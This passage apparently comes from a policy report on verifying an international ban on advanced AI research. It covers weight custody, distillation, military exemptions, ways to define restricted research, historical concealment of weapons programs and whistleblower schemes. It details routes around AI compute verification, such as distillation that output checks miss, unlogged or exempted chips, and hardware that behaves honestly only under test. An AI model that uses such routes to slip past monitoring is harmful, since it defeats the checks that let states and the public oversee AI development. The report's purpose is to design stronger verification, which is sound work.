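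If the owner is the violator, it would probably know the seed, since its own servers use it. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the checking server is honest, that nobody can alter the log or predict which answers the server will check, and that there are no covert channels or physical thefts. A verifier facing a dishonest owner would have to ensure all of this itself. The verifier would also need the weights on the checking server, which would create another copy to guard, and the owner would have to trust the verifier with that copy.

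### Approved models and stray copies

If weights get out, the verifier can make them harder to use. Declared chips could compute the hash of any model they load and refuse to run models that are not on an approved list. A list of forbidden models would be easier to draw up but nearly useless, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Scher notes that the proprietary software on today's chips makes it hard for the chips to prove which model they are running. MIRI would use network taps to check which model is running from outside the chip.

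As long as the verifier controls the check, a list of approved models prevents a dishonest owner from running a secretly improved model on declared chips under an approved model's name. But the list has no effect on hidden chips, where a covert project would most want to use its copy of the weights.

The verifier can also compare any model it finds elsewhere with the declared ones. A matching hash would prove that the model was an exact copy. Further training usually changes most weights only slightly, so an altered copy would still resemble the original far more than a separately trained model would. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers keep a secure record of every change to a model, which would show whether one declared version came from another.

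If inspectors could reach the suspicious model only through an online service, they could compare many of its answers with those of the declared model. Similar answers would be weaker evidence than matching weights, since two models can behave alike without sharing weights. These comparisons work equally well whether a thief or the owner is running the model, but only after someone has found it. If the agreement banned undeclared copies, finding one would prove a violation, whatever the party was using it for.

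### Open weights and distillation

Custody of declared weights can't keep a covert project from using models that anyone can download. At most, it denies the project the best closed models' lead over open ones, which may be only several months. An agreement could forbid developers from publishing more weights. The closest precedent Scher finds for international controls on software is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its control list.

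A project could narrow the remaining gap through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had improved by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger R1. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, the set would be about 16 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of the size of a 1 TB model, and 128 H100s could generate it in 17 hours.

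Training on the examples also takes little compute. One pass with an open 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or three days on the small project's 16 chips. That is less than a fifth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

The check on outputs would not detect distillation, because every answer is exactly what the declared model should have produced. The verifier could limit how much text each customer receives and look for customers who send long, systematic series of questions. This might catch an outsider, but the model's owner could get around it by inventing many customers, as a party could when renting chips. The distilled model would probably be weaker than the original, especially on tasks its training examples did not cover.

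Scher's first defense is to prevent developers from training models that can automate research. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research skill. These limits would come too late for the models that already write most of Anthropic's code.

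## Exemptions and definitions that allow unlogged work

All the routes so far involve breaking a rule, but the rules themselves may let a party leave work out of the log. The agreement might exempt certain users, most likely the military and intelligence services, or its definition of restricted research might not cover the work. An inspector who found such work would have no violation to report.

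### Exemptions in existing AI law

Two of the best-known legal texts on AI contain military exemptions. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company uses them. The Act still covers systems that also have civilian uses. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, exempts national defense entirely. Governments may also decline to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. Both texts also exempt most research on systems that have not yet been released.

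These exclusions are tolerable in laws meant mainly to protect people from harmful uses of AI. In a ban on research, the same wording would let a defense ministry hire the country's best developer, classify the contract and run the work on unlogged chips. The verifier could not check whether the purpose was military, because the contract would be secret. An exempt site with 10,000 H100s would need only about four days to repeat every published experiment behind Barnett's 36 innovations.

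### Uranium for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer precedent. It bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons but not from powering submarines with reactors. Inspectors check only "peaceful nuclear activities", and a navy's reactor is not one. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for each state's inspection agreement, therefore includes a procedure in paragraph 14 for taking uranium out of inspection.

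The state must tell the IAEA what the activity is and make clear that the material is not under a separate promise of peaceful use and won't go into nuclear weapons while inspections are suspended. The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. Inspections stop "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity" and resume once it returns to peaceful use. In the meantime, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and of any exports.

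The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". It has no say over whether the state should have the submarine, though it can negotiate when the uranium leaves and returns.

This clause became disputed in 2021, when the United States and Britain agreed under the AUKUS pact to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia told the IAEA in March 2023 that it wanted to negotiate an arrangement. By May, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023), inspectors had checked the planned construction site against its declared design and visited a naval base. Australia said it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the program. It plans to receive the reactors for the submarines it builds as complete, welded units,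 which should make the fuel harder to remove.

China has objected from the start, mainly over who has the right to decide. SHINE's *China opposes IAEA using budget for AUKUS-related safeguards activities* reported that China's envoy called AUKUS "a sheer act of nuclear proliferation" and argued that the IAEA's staff can make only those arrangements that member states authorize. He considered any arrangement invalid without a consensus among members. Mayhew, writing for the European Leadership Network, says the opponents have mainly asked for a special committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors to negotiate a model arrangement.

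The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA's statute allows it to negotiate with each state directly and in confidence. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), they also argue that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors. Once Australia and the IAEA's staff agree on an arrangement, it will go to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board could reject it. Australia and the staff had not agreed on one as of September 2026, three and a half years after Australia's request.

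South Korea has since begun the same process, formally notifying the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to start consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It plans to make the fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to 20 percent or less, so inspectors would have more stages to check than with a sealed reactor from abroad. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reported that in November, China's ambassador said all member states should decide how to monitor this fuel, and the US State Department answered that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate.

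Submarine fuel can go uninspected for long periods while the vessel is at sea. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said the agency would seek an "ironclad guarantee" that nobody diverts it, according to Reuters' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). But paragraph 14 doesn't specify what such a guarantee would involve.

### Taking chips out of inspection

An AI agreement could copy paragraph 14. A party would tell the verifier how many chips of each type it was withdrawing and for how long, and normal logging would resume when the chips returned. This would be better than a blanket exclusion, because the verifier could still account for every chip. A party caught with an unreported cluster couldn't later excuse it as military.

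The clause would protect much less in AI than it does with uranium. If a state had made a bomb with uranium, that uranium would be missing from the stock, but chips come back unchanged whatever they have computed, and researchers can keep what they learned. Counting the withdrawn chips gives the verifier only an upper limit on the work those chips could have done.

An agreement with no exemption would close this gap, but states may refuse to sign it. Harack and colleagues write that the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Even if a log recorded only total computing, a sudden rise at an intelligence agency might warn a rival of a coming operation. A government might also fear that inspectors would map its data centers as targets.

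The nuclear precedent is discouraging because the strongest military powers never had to accept full inspection. The United States, Britain and China have nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they accept inspections only at facilities they have offered to open. Under an AI agreement led by the United States and China, each would have to open its military computing to the other, which neither has done with its nuclear weapons work.

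MIRI's draft treaty has no military exemption, but it makes inspections at sensitive sites less intrusive. Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated checks there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. If the verifier could not get enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some military data centers may exceed the 16-chip limit while doing nothing related to AI, and that states might see different rules for different sites as unfair.

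One compromise is to exempt a fixed number of chips at sites the verifier knows about. Inspectors could count the chips, seal them in place and meter their power without seeing the work. The number is hard to choose. A cap of 1,000 H100s would allow the whole medium project. Lowering it to 100 would stretch the work behind Barnett's innovations from six weeks to about 14 months, but a large military would probably want far more chips than that. Limiting the connections between the chips, which the draft also allows, would hinder large training runs but not small experiments.

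Managed access would let inspectors into a secret site under conditions that protect its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses it for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where another state suspects a violation. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. Inspectors can still learn a lot about a chemical plant with its computers logged off, but logging off a data center's computers would hide the evidence they need.

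Inspectors would therefore need a way to read records without taking them away. Paragraph 8 of the standard nuclear agreement allows a state to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where the IAEA examines it. A military data center could similarly send out only hashes and totals and keep the underlying code on site, where inspectors could examine selected jobs. Negotiating each visit would take time, during which the host might delete files, but it could not produce substitutes that matched the hashes already sent.

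A military could also avoid the problem by moving its AI chips out of its most secret buildings, so that inspectors would have no reason to enter them. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. But the military would then depend on a network link that an enemy could cut.

AI-enabled weapons may need an exemption. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centers verifiable, but they think checks on these weapons would remain limited. This matters less for a research ban, because a drone has little computing power compared with a data center. The verifier would still need to know how many chips went into weapons, so that a party couldn't claim that a thousand missing chips were in its drones.

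### Four ways to define restricted research

States sometimes leave an activity out of a treaty because they can't check it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. The superpowers went on testing underground. A definition of restricted research could similarly allow some work to continue, whether or not the drafters intended it.

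MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It names four areas: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, chip manufacturing and chip design. It encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. MIRI's researchers say they do not yet have a good, specific definition that inspectors could apply.

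Three borderline projects, with invented computing figures, show what different definitions would let through. One group uses 10^20 FLOP on experiments and finds a way to run existing models with half the computing. A second group uses 10^21 FLOP on experiments that train models to check their own reasoning for deception, which also makes them better at mathematics. A third group uses a single run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model to design catalysts.

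| Definition | Cheaper inference | Safety technique | Catalyst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold: approval above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Banned topics: the draft's four areas | Probably allowed | Depends on whether it counts as safety or training | Allowed |
| Research that advances general capabilities | Disputed | Banned, if anyone measures the gain | Allowed, unless its methods prove to be general |
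| Only permitted methods, in every job | Banned | Banned | Allowed if its methods are already known |

A compute threshold would require approval only for the catalyst model, which is probably the least worrying of the three projects. The other two could each lawfully run on 16 unmonitored chips in under two days. But a threshold has the advantage that a log can show whether someone crossed it, with no argument about what the research was for.

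Honest researchers can easily follow a ban on specific topics if the topics are concrete. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. AI research is harder to list because a new method may not fit any existing heading. The draft's first area covers methods for "training" general-purpose systems, so it seems to leave out the inference method that gets twice as many tokens from each chip. With that method, the small project could run 320 AI researchers instead of 160. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban needs to cover advances in inference too. A list would also miss any approach to AI that its drafters had not considered, so the draft keeps open the option of restricting other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI.

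A ban on research that "advances general capabilities" avoids the problem of naming topics, but researchers may not know what a project advances until they finish it. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, which would have looked like a specialized application. The draft partly allows for this by requiring states to set up a secure channel where researchers can report accidental discoveries, but a party acting in bad faith would not report them.

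Such a rule also depends on words like the draft's "significantly" and "dramatically". A party could argue that no single 5 percent saving in training costs is dramatic, although ten in a row would cut the cost by 40 percent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes a similar complaint about the White House accord, in which companies say they "believe" they "should" adopt controls. The writer, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies, says a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a commitment. A number, such as a maximum score on an agreed test, would be easier to enforce, but developers could stop just short of it.

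A list of permitted methods lets the least through, because anything new is banned until someone approves it. MIRI would apply its list only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so it would miss both the inference method and the experiments on the safety technique. Extending the list to every job would catch both, but it would require much more reviewing and might still allow new combinations of old methods.

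The broader list would also conflict with the draft treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest a strong field of safety research with years of success as one condition for ending the restrictions. A rule that stopped safety researchers from trying new methods would delay meeting this condition.

### Changing the rules as research changes

These gaps would matter less if the agreement defined what must be logged separately from what is banned. Under the standard nuclear agreement, inspectors look for uranium diverted to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so they don't have to show what a state did with it. An AI agreement could similarly require a log of every job on any cluster above a certain size. Leaving a job out would then be a violation even if the research was lawful. But the verifier would also collect records of much harmless work, and companies and militaries would object to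 that.

The draft treaty divides restricted research into "prohibited" research, which must stop, and "controlled" research, a category for borderline work that may continue under monitoring. All three projects could be classed as controlled, which would allow safety research to continue. But each state would monitor its own controlled research and make it available for international review, so the reviewers would depend on the state's honesty about what it had found.

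An international body with a representative from every member state would decide which research belonged in each category, answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions. A researcher who asked whether an idea was allowed would have to describe it to people from rival governments, which could spread a dangerous idea to the states best able to use it.

Revisions would also take time, and research done before a gap closed would have been lawful. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year through such a gap, a six-month delay would allow a gain of about 1.7-fold, and the researchers would still know the methods behind it after the gap closed.

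The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about manufacturing atomic weapons secret from the moment it was created, even if a private citizen had worked it out, unless officials released it. Scher and colleagues cite the law as a precedent but note that US courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

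The submarine dispute suggests that the agreement should also state who has the final say. More than fifty years after the IAEA published its template, member states still disagree about whether its staff can negotiate an arrangement without their consent. An AI agreement would need a rule for deadlock. If new methods were allowed until the body banned them, a party could protect its research by delaying the vote. If they were banned until approved, either the United States or China might be able to hold up the other's safety research by withholding consent.

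## How states have hidden weapons programs from inspectors

No state has yet had an attested log to evade, so the best evidence of how one would do it comes from evasion of older treaties. The German schools in Russia and the Khan network moved banned work abroad, but the five governments discussed here hid theirs mostly at home, sometimes next door to a building inspectors were visiting.

### Iraq before 1995

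Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. From the early 1980s, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium with electromagnets. The Federation of American Scientists lists Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Sharqat as sites of this work. The inspectors missed it because their job was to account for declared material at declared sites. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the secret program operated in buildings next to declared ones.

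After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights of access. An Iraqi engineer who had fled to American forces described the magnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium. That June, Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a base near Fallujah, but the inspectors photographed trucks driving the equipment away, and Iraq soon admitted to the enrichment program. Iraq did not disclose until August 1995 that, after invading Kuwait in 1990, it had also started a crash program to build a bomb with uranium from reactor fuel that was under inspection. The IAEA found that Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel, but that the plan could have shortened the time Iraq needed to build a bomb.

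Iraq's biological weapons stayed hidden longer, even with inspectors based in Baghdad. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) contains a report from UNSCOM, the commission disarming Iraq. It describes a program that restarted in 1985 and had its own factory, Al Hakam, by the end of the decade. Iraq later said it had made at least 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 liters of anthrax. It loaded biological agents into 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It also took over civilian plants, including one that made foot-and-mouth vaccine. Until July 1995, Iraq admitted only to defensive research by ten people.

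In autumn 1991 a UN team visited ten sites in Iraq, including vaccine plants and a blood bank, and found no biological weapons, according to CBW Events' *October 2016 selections* (2016). By April 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at the Al Hakam factory, as the United Nations reported at the time, but they could not show what the factory had made before the war. Because the same equipment can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, UNSCOM monitored 79 sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries or dairies. It knew of only five that had played a significant part in Iraq's biological weapons program.

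The first strong evidence was that in 1988 Iraq had imported very large quantities of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. According to FAS, Iraq told inspectors that the Ministry of Health had wanted it for hospital laboratories. In February 1995 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, said the imports could have grown up to 3.3 tons of bacteria, far more than medicine required. When inspectors asked to see the medium or the paperwork, Iraq replied that both had been destroyed in the uprisings of 1991, Wright (1995) reported in the *Los Angeles Times*.

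On 1 July 1995 the missing growth medium forced Iraq to admit to making biological agents, but Iraq did not admit to putting them in weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and for long periods the head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. His defection forced Iraq to admit within ten days to the biological bombs and warheads, and Iraq blamed him for the secrecy. Iraqi officials then directed the inspectors to a farm where a locked chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents. In December the United Nations (1995) said that, without Iraq's admissions, the inspectors would have needed "considerable periods of time" to resolve their concerns.

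The documents remained useful for years. According to the United Nations (1997), Iraq denied that its intelligence service had taken part in the nuclear program until the IAEA presented copies of Iraq's own papers.

### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspections begin until May 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process.

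The samples let inspectors check North Korea's declaration in ways that paperwork could not. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match. Part of the plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can work out when someone last purified it. By July, analysis had shown that the samples matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor each other, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The americium pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. The IAEA concluded that North Korea might have more plutonium than it had declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

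Waste from the earlier rounds could have settled this. In September inspectors briefly visited a building that appeared to have one story, and learned afterwards that it also had a level below ground. According to a United Nations account, the United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures of the kind that store nuclear waste, which North Korea had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage. North Korea refused further access because the sites were military, and objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence.

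The IAEA formally demanded access in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication". In 1996 it was still refusing to let inspectors sample or monitor the waste tanks (United Nations, 1996), and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had needed only two months to show that the declaration was false, but nobody managed to make North Korea correct it.

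### Iran's enrichment sites

Iran began secret work on centrifuges in 1985 and later bought designs and parts from the Khan network. Inspectors visited its declared reactors during these years but had little power to search elsewhere. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a large nuclear plant at Natanz, partly underground. The group may have got this information from a foreign intelligence service. In 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second plant, inside a mountain near Qom, a few days before the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew of it.

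Iran tested its first centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. In 2003 it kept inspectors from taking samples there for months while it renovated the building. When inspectors later swabbed the site, they still found particles of enriched uranium.

Swabs later exposed older work too. Inspectors sampled three more suspected sites, at least some of them after tips from other governments, and found processed uranium at all three. Baker notes that Iran struggled to explain it. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared program that ran until the early 2000s. At two of them, the particles were still detectable more than 15 years after the work ended.

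### The Soviet Union and Syria

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its program. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments suspected a weapons program but learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip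 downwind of the laboratory.

Syria's case is different because it declared much of what it had. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which ships had taken away for destruction by the middle of 2014. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then found traces of nerve agents and their ingredients that Syria's declaration did not explain. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly over the following decade without closing the gaps, and its air force used sarin again in 2017. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons program, compared with the fewer than 30 that Assad's government had declared.

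### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain justified their March 2003 invasion of Iraq by saying it still had chemical and biological weapons. It had almost none. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons, with no inspectors present and few reliable records. It also lied about the destruction, claiming to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was making its own engines.

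Inspectors could not confirm that Iraq's weapons were gone. The United Nations (1996) reported that "relatively minor, but highly significant, quantities" remained unaccounted for. The United Nations (1999) blamed incomplete declarations, secret destruction and a practice of concealment. These findings were accurate, but governments mistakenly treated weapons that inspectors couldn't account for as weapons that Iraq probably had.

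Informants did not correct the mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records an August 1995 meeting in Amman at which Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed those weapons on his orders. Western governments gave this less weight than his revelations about the programs. They also relied on an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories and later admitted that he had made them up. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active program in about 700 inspections, but the invasion went ahead. A long search afterwards found only some old, degraded munitions.

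The same mistake is possible with chips. If a company scrapped 1,000 H100s and kept no proof, the chip balance would show the same gap as if a medium project had hidden them. An agreement should therefore require inspectors to witness the scrapping of chips. A gap is a reason to inspect, but it is weak evidence that chips were hidden.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen deceived regulators with software that detected official emissions tests, partly from how the steering wheel moved. Diesel cars it sold in the United States from 2008 ran their pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

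Regulators missed this for years because they tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published routine. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the trunks of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The researchers had not been looking for cheating, and the group that paid for the study had expected American diesels to be clean. The results came out in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

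A chip might sign honest records only while inspectors are testing it. The verifier could run the equivalent of the road test by taking its own power readings during ordinary work, at times the party can't predict, and comparing them with the log.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | How it was hidden | Hidden for | What first exposed it | What inspectors had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
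| Iraq, enrichment | Buildings beside inspected ones | About 9 years | A defecting engineer, then photographs | Undeclared work at a site they visited |
| Iraq, biological | Civilian plants and false declarations | 10 years | Missing growth medium, then Kamel's defection | The past use of a factory they were filming |
| North Korea | A false account of plutonium work | About 3 years | Samples that did not match the declaration | Little, once they had access |
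| Iran | Undeclared plants and workshops | 17 years | An exile group | Sites they had little power to search for |
| Soviet Union | A civilian drug and vaccine organization | 17 years | A defector | Everything, as the treaty had no inspections |
| Syria | A partial declaration | Under a year for the first gaps, over a decade for the rest | Samples that did not match the declaration | Dozens of possible sites |
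| Iraq, 2003 | Weapons already destroyed in secret | Does not apply | A search after the invasion | Proof that the weapons were gone |
| Volkswagen | Software that recognized tests | About 6 years | Measurements on the road | Behavior outside the laboratory |

The first strong evidence came from people in three of the six weapons programs, and from a mismatch between what the state declared and what inspectors could measure or count in the other three. This split is partly a matter of judgment. The Sverdlovsk deaths, for example, had aroused suspicion ten years before Pasechnik defected. Routine checks of declared material at declared sites did not uncover a separate secret facility in any of the six programs.

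Known sites often provided cover for weapons work. Iraq worked on enrichment at the same campus as its inspected reactors, North Korea did undeclared plutonium separation in a laboratory it had declared, and Soviet weapons scientists worked for an organization that also made real vaccines. Specialists, deliveries and unusual equipment attract less suspicion at a site that has a known reason for them. A declared data center would give restricted research the same cover, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a site is free of such research just because it is open to inspection.

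Four of the six programs stayed hidden for nine years or more. The two found most quickly, in North Korea and Syria, were discovered soon after inspectors gained the right to take samples. These two cases suggest, but can't prove, that access matters a great deal.

These cases are also a biased sample, because historians can study only the programs that somebody exposed or a government admitted to. A program with no defector and no stray particles would be missing from the table, and its absence would make informants and samples look more reliable than they are. The table therefore can't show what share of secret programs inspectors catch.

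Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain unknown. First, a bomb deters enemies only if they know about it, so states that build one have a motive to reveal it. Second, new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI research, since a party can benefit from a better training method without telling anyone. Even with nuclear programs, inspectors often can't rule out secret work. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its strongest inspection rules.

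### How far the comparison holds for AI

Uranium work contaminates the site, and Iran could not remove the traces by renovating a building, but computing leaves no such residue. If the staff had wiped the drives, an inspector who reached a covert site a year after the research ended might find chips, electricity bills and people who remembered the work, but no record of it. The closest equivalent to the samples inspectors took in North Korea is rerunning a logged job, which works only for declared chips.

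Baker, who later led the RAND paper on verifying AI agreements, reads the nuclear record more hopefully, noting that the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. These systems grew out of weaker ones. The negotiators who designed the IAEA's standard inspections around 1970 left out any real search for secret sites. Historians suggest that the negotiators expected spy agencies to find such sites, thought most states could not build them, and considered wider access politically impossible. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began taking environmental samples and gained the right to visit suspected sites at short notice in states that agreed.

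Baker argues that the main obstacles to checking AI chips, such as secrecy and cost, could become no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. To prepare for AI inspections, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could easily strengthen. Ease of strengthening matters because each state had to approve the IAEA's stronger rules separately, and some never did.

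This optimism applies only partly to a research ban. Baker considers training on thousands of specialized chips and says that algorithms and data are harder to track. States have also made few known attempts to cheat the strongest nuclear verification systems, so the clean record of those systems is limited evidence of what they could catch.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more cautious. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty of that year did not cover underground tests.

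Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The science could have settled little. In a hypothetical year with 100 suspicious tremors, one of them a test, three visits chosen at random would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven visits a 7 percent chance. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity makes a weaker tremor. They were right, but it was uncertain how easily a state could do this in secret, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

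Daley expects the same argument over AI, made worse by a feedback loop. A state that fears spying will limit what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which will increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't break this loop, because software that can detect a banned training run can also work out a rival's research schedule from harmless-looking records. Daley would design monitors so that the inspected state can verify what they collected and passed on, but he calls it conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state. He also wants rivals to test such systems together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and he thinks that is too long to wait for AI.

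The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organization, goes further and rejects the comparison between arms control and AI. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology, and states compete for its inputs, such as chips, energy and talent. The objection is stronger against a ban on research than against a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips but have no unit for counting ideas.

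Speed may be the biggest difference between hidden weapons programs and hidden AI research. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Daley writes that a system which detects a banned training run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". Iraq hid its enrichment program for about nine years without producing a bomb, while the medium project could repeat every published experiment on Barnett's list in six weeks.

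## Whistleblowers, citizens and intelligence agencies

Some people have to know about any hidden research. Baker and colleagues therefore count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six layers of checks. These layers don't rely on the log or the chips, so they could expose any of the bypass routes, including tampering with the log. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews could check a wide range of claims about AI. But there is little evidence on how often these methods would succeed. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three layers would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

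Besides researchers, the people who might know about a hidden data center include the builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants it needs. Tampering with chips takes hardware security experts, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students. The verifier could offer most of the leading ones a way to report.

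### A safe way to report

Encrypted messages offer little protection to a whistleblower whose employer can watch the screen. Baker and colleagues suggest meeting in person instead, in a building that the verifier guards. The party being verified would regularly send its relevant staff there, and every visit would last equally long so that nobody outside could tell who had reported anything. Two half-hour visits a year for each of 300 people would take 300 hours in total. A company like TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, would have to send only the most relevant ones.

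The party might leave people off the list or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, and ask visitors about things that someone in their job should know. An impostor could also use the visit to report the deception.

Some employees who don't know of a violation could still help expose one. During a visit, an engineer could read what the party had declared about the engineer's own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's officials could see. The engineer might notice that a cluster declared idle in March had been busy all month. The verifier would take only a hash of the declaration, to confirm that the party had made the same one elsewhere. This could work well at declared organizations, but not at a secret military laboratory, which would not send anyone to read the declarations.

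Reporting can end a career, so a whistleblower program may have to pay people to do it. Scher's model is the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. If someone's information leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC awards 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. The program began in 2011 and had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by 2024. In fiscal year 2025 it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, or about $1.25 million each (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The year before, it had awarded $255 million to 47 people. The average award fell to a historic low in fiscal year 2026 (Wang, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, 2026).

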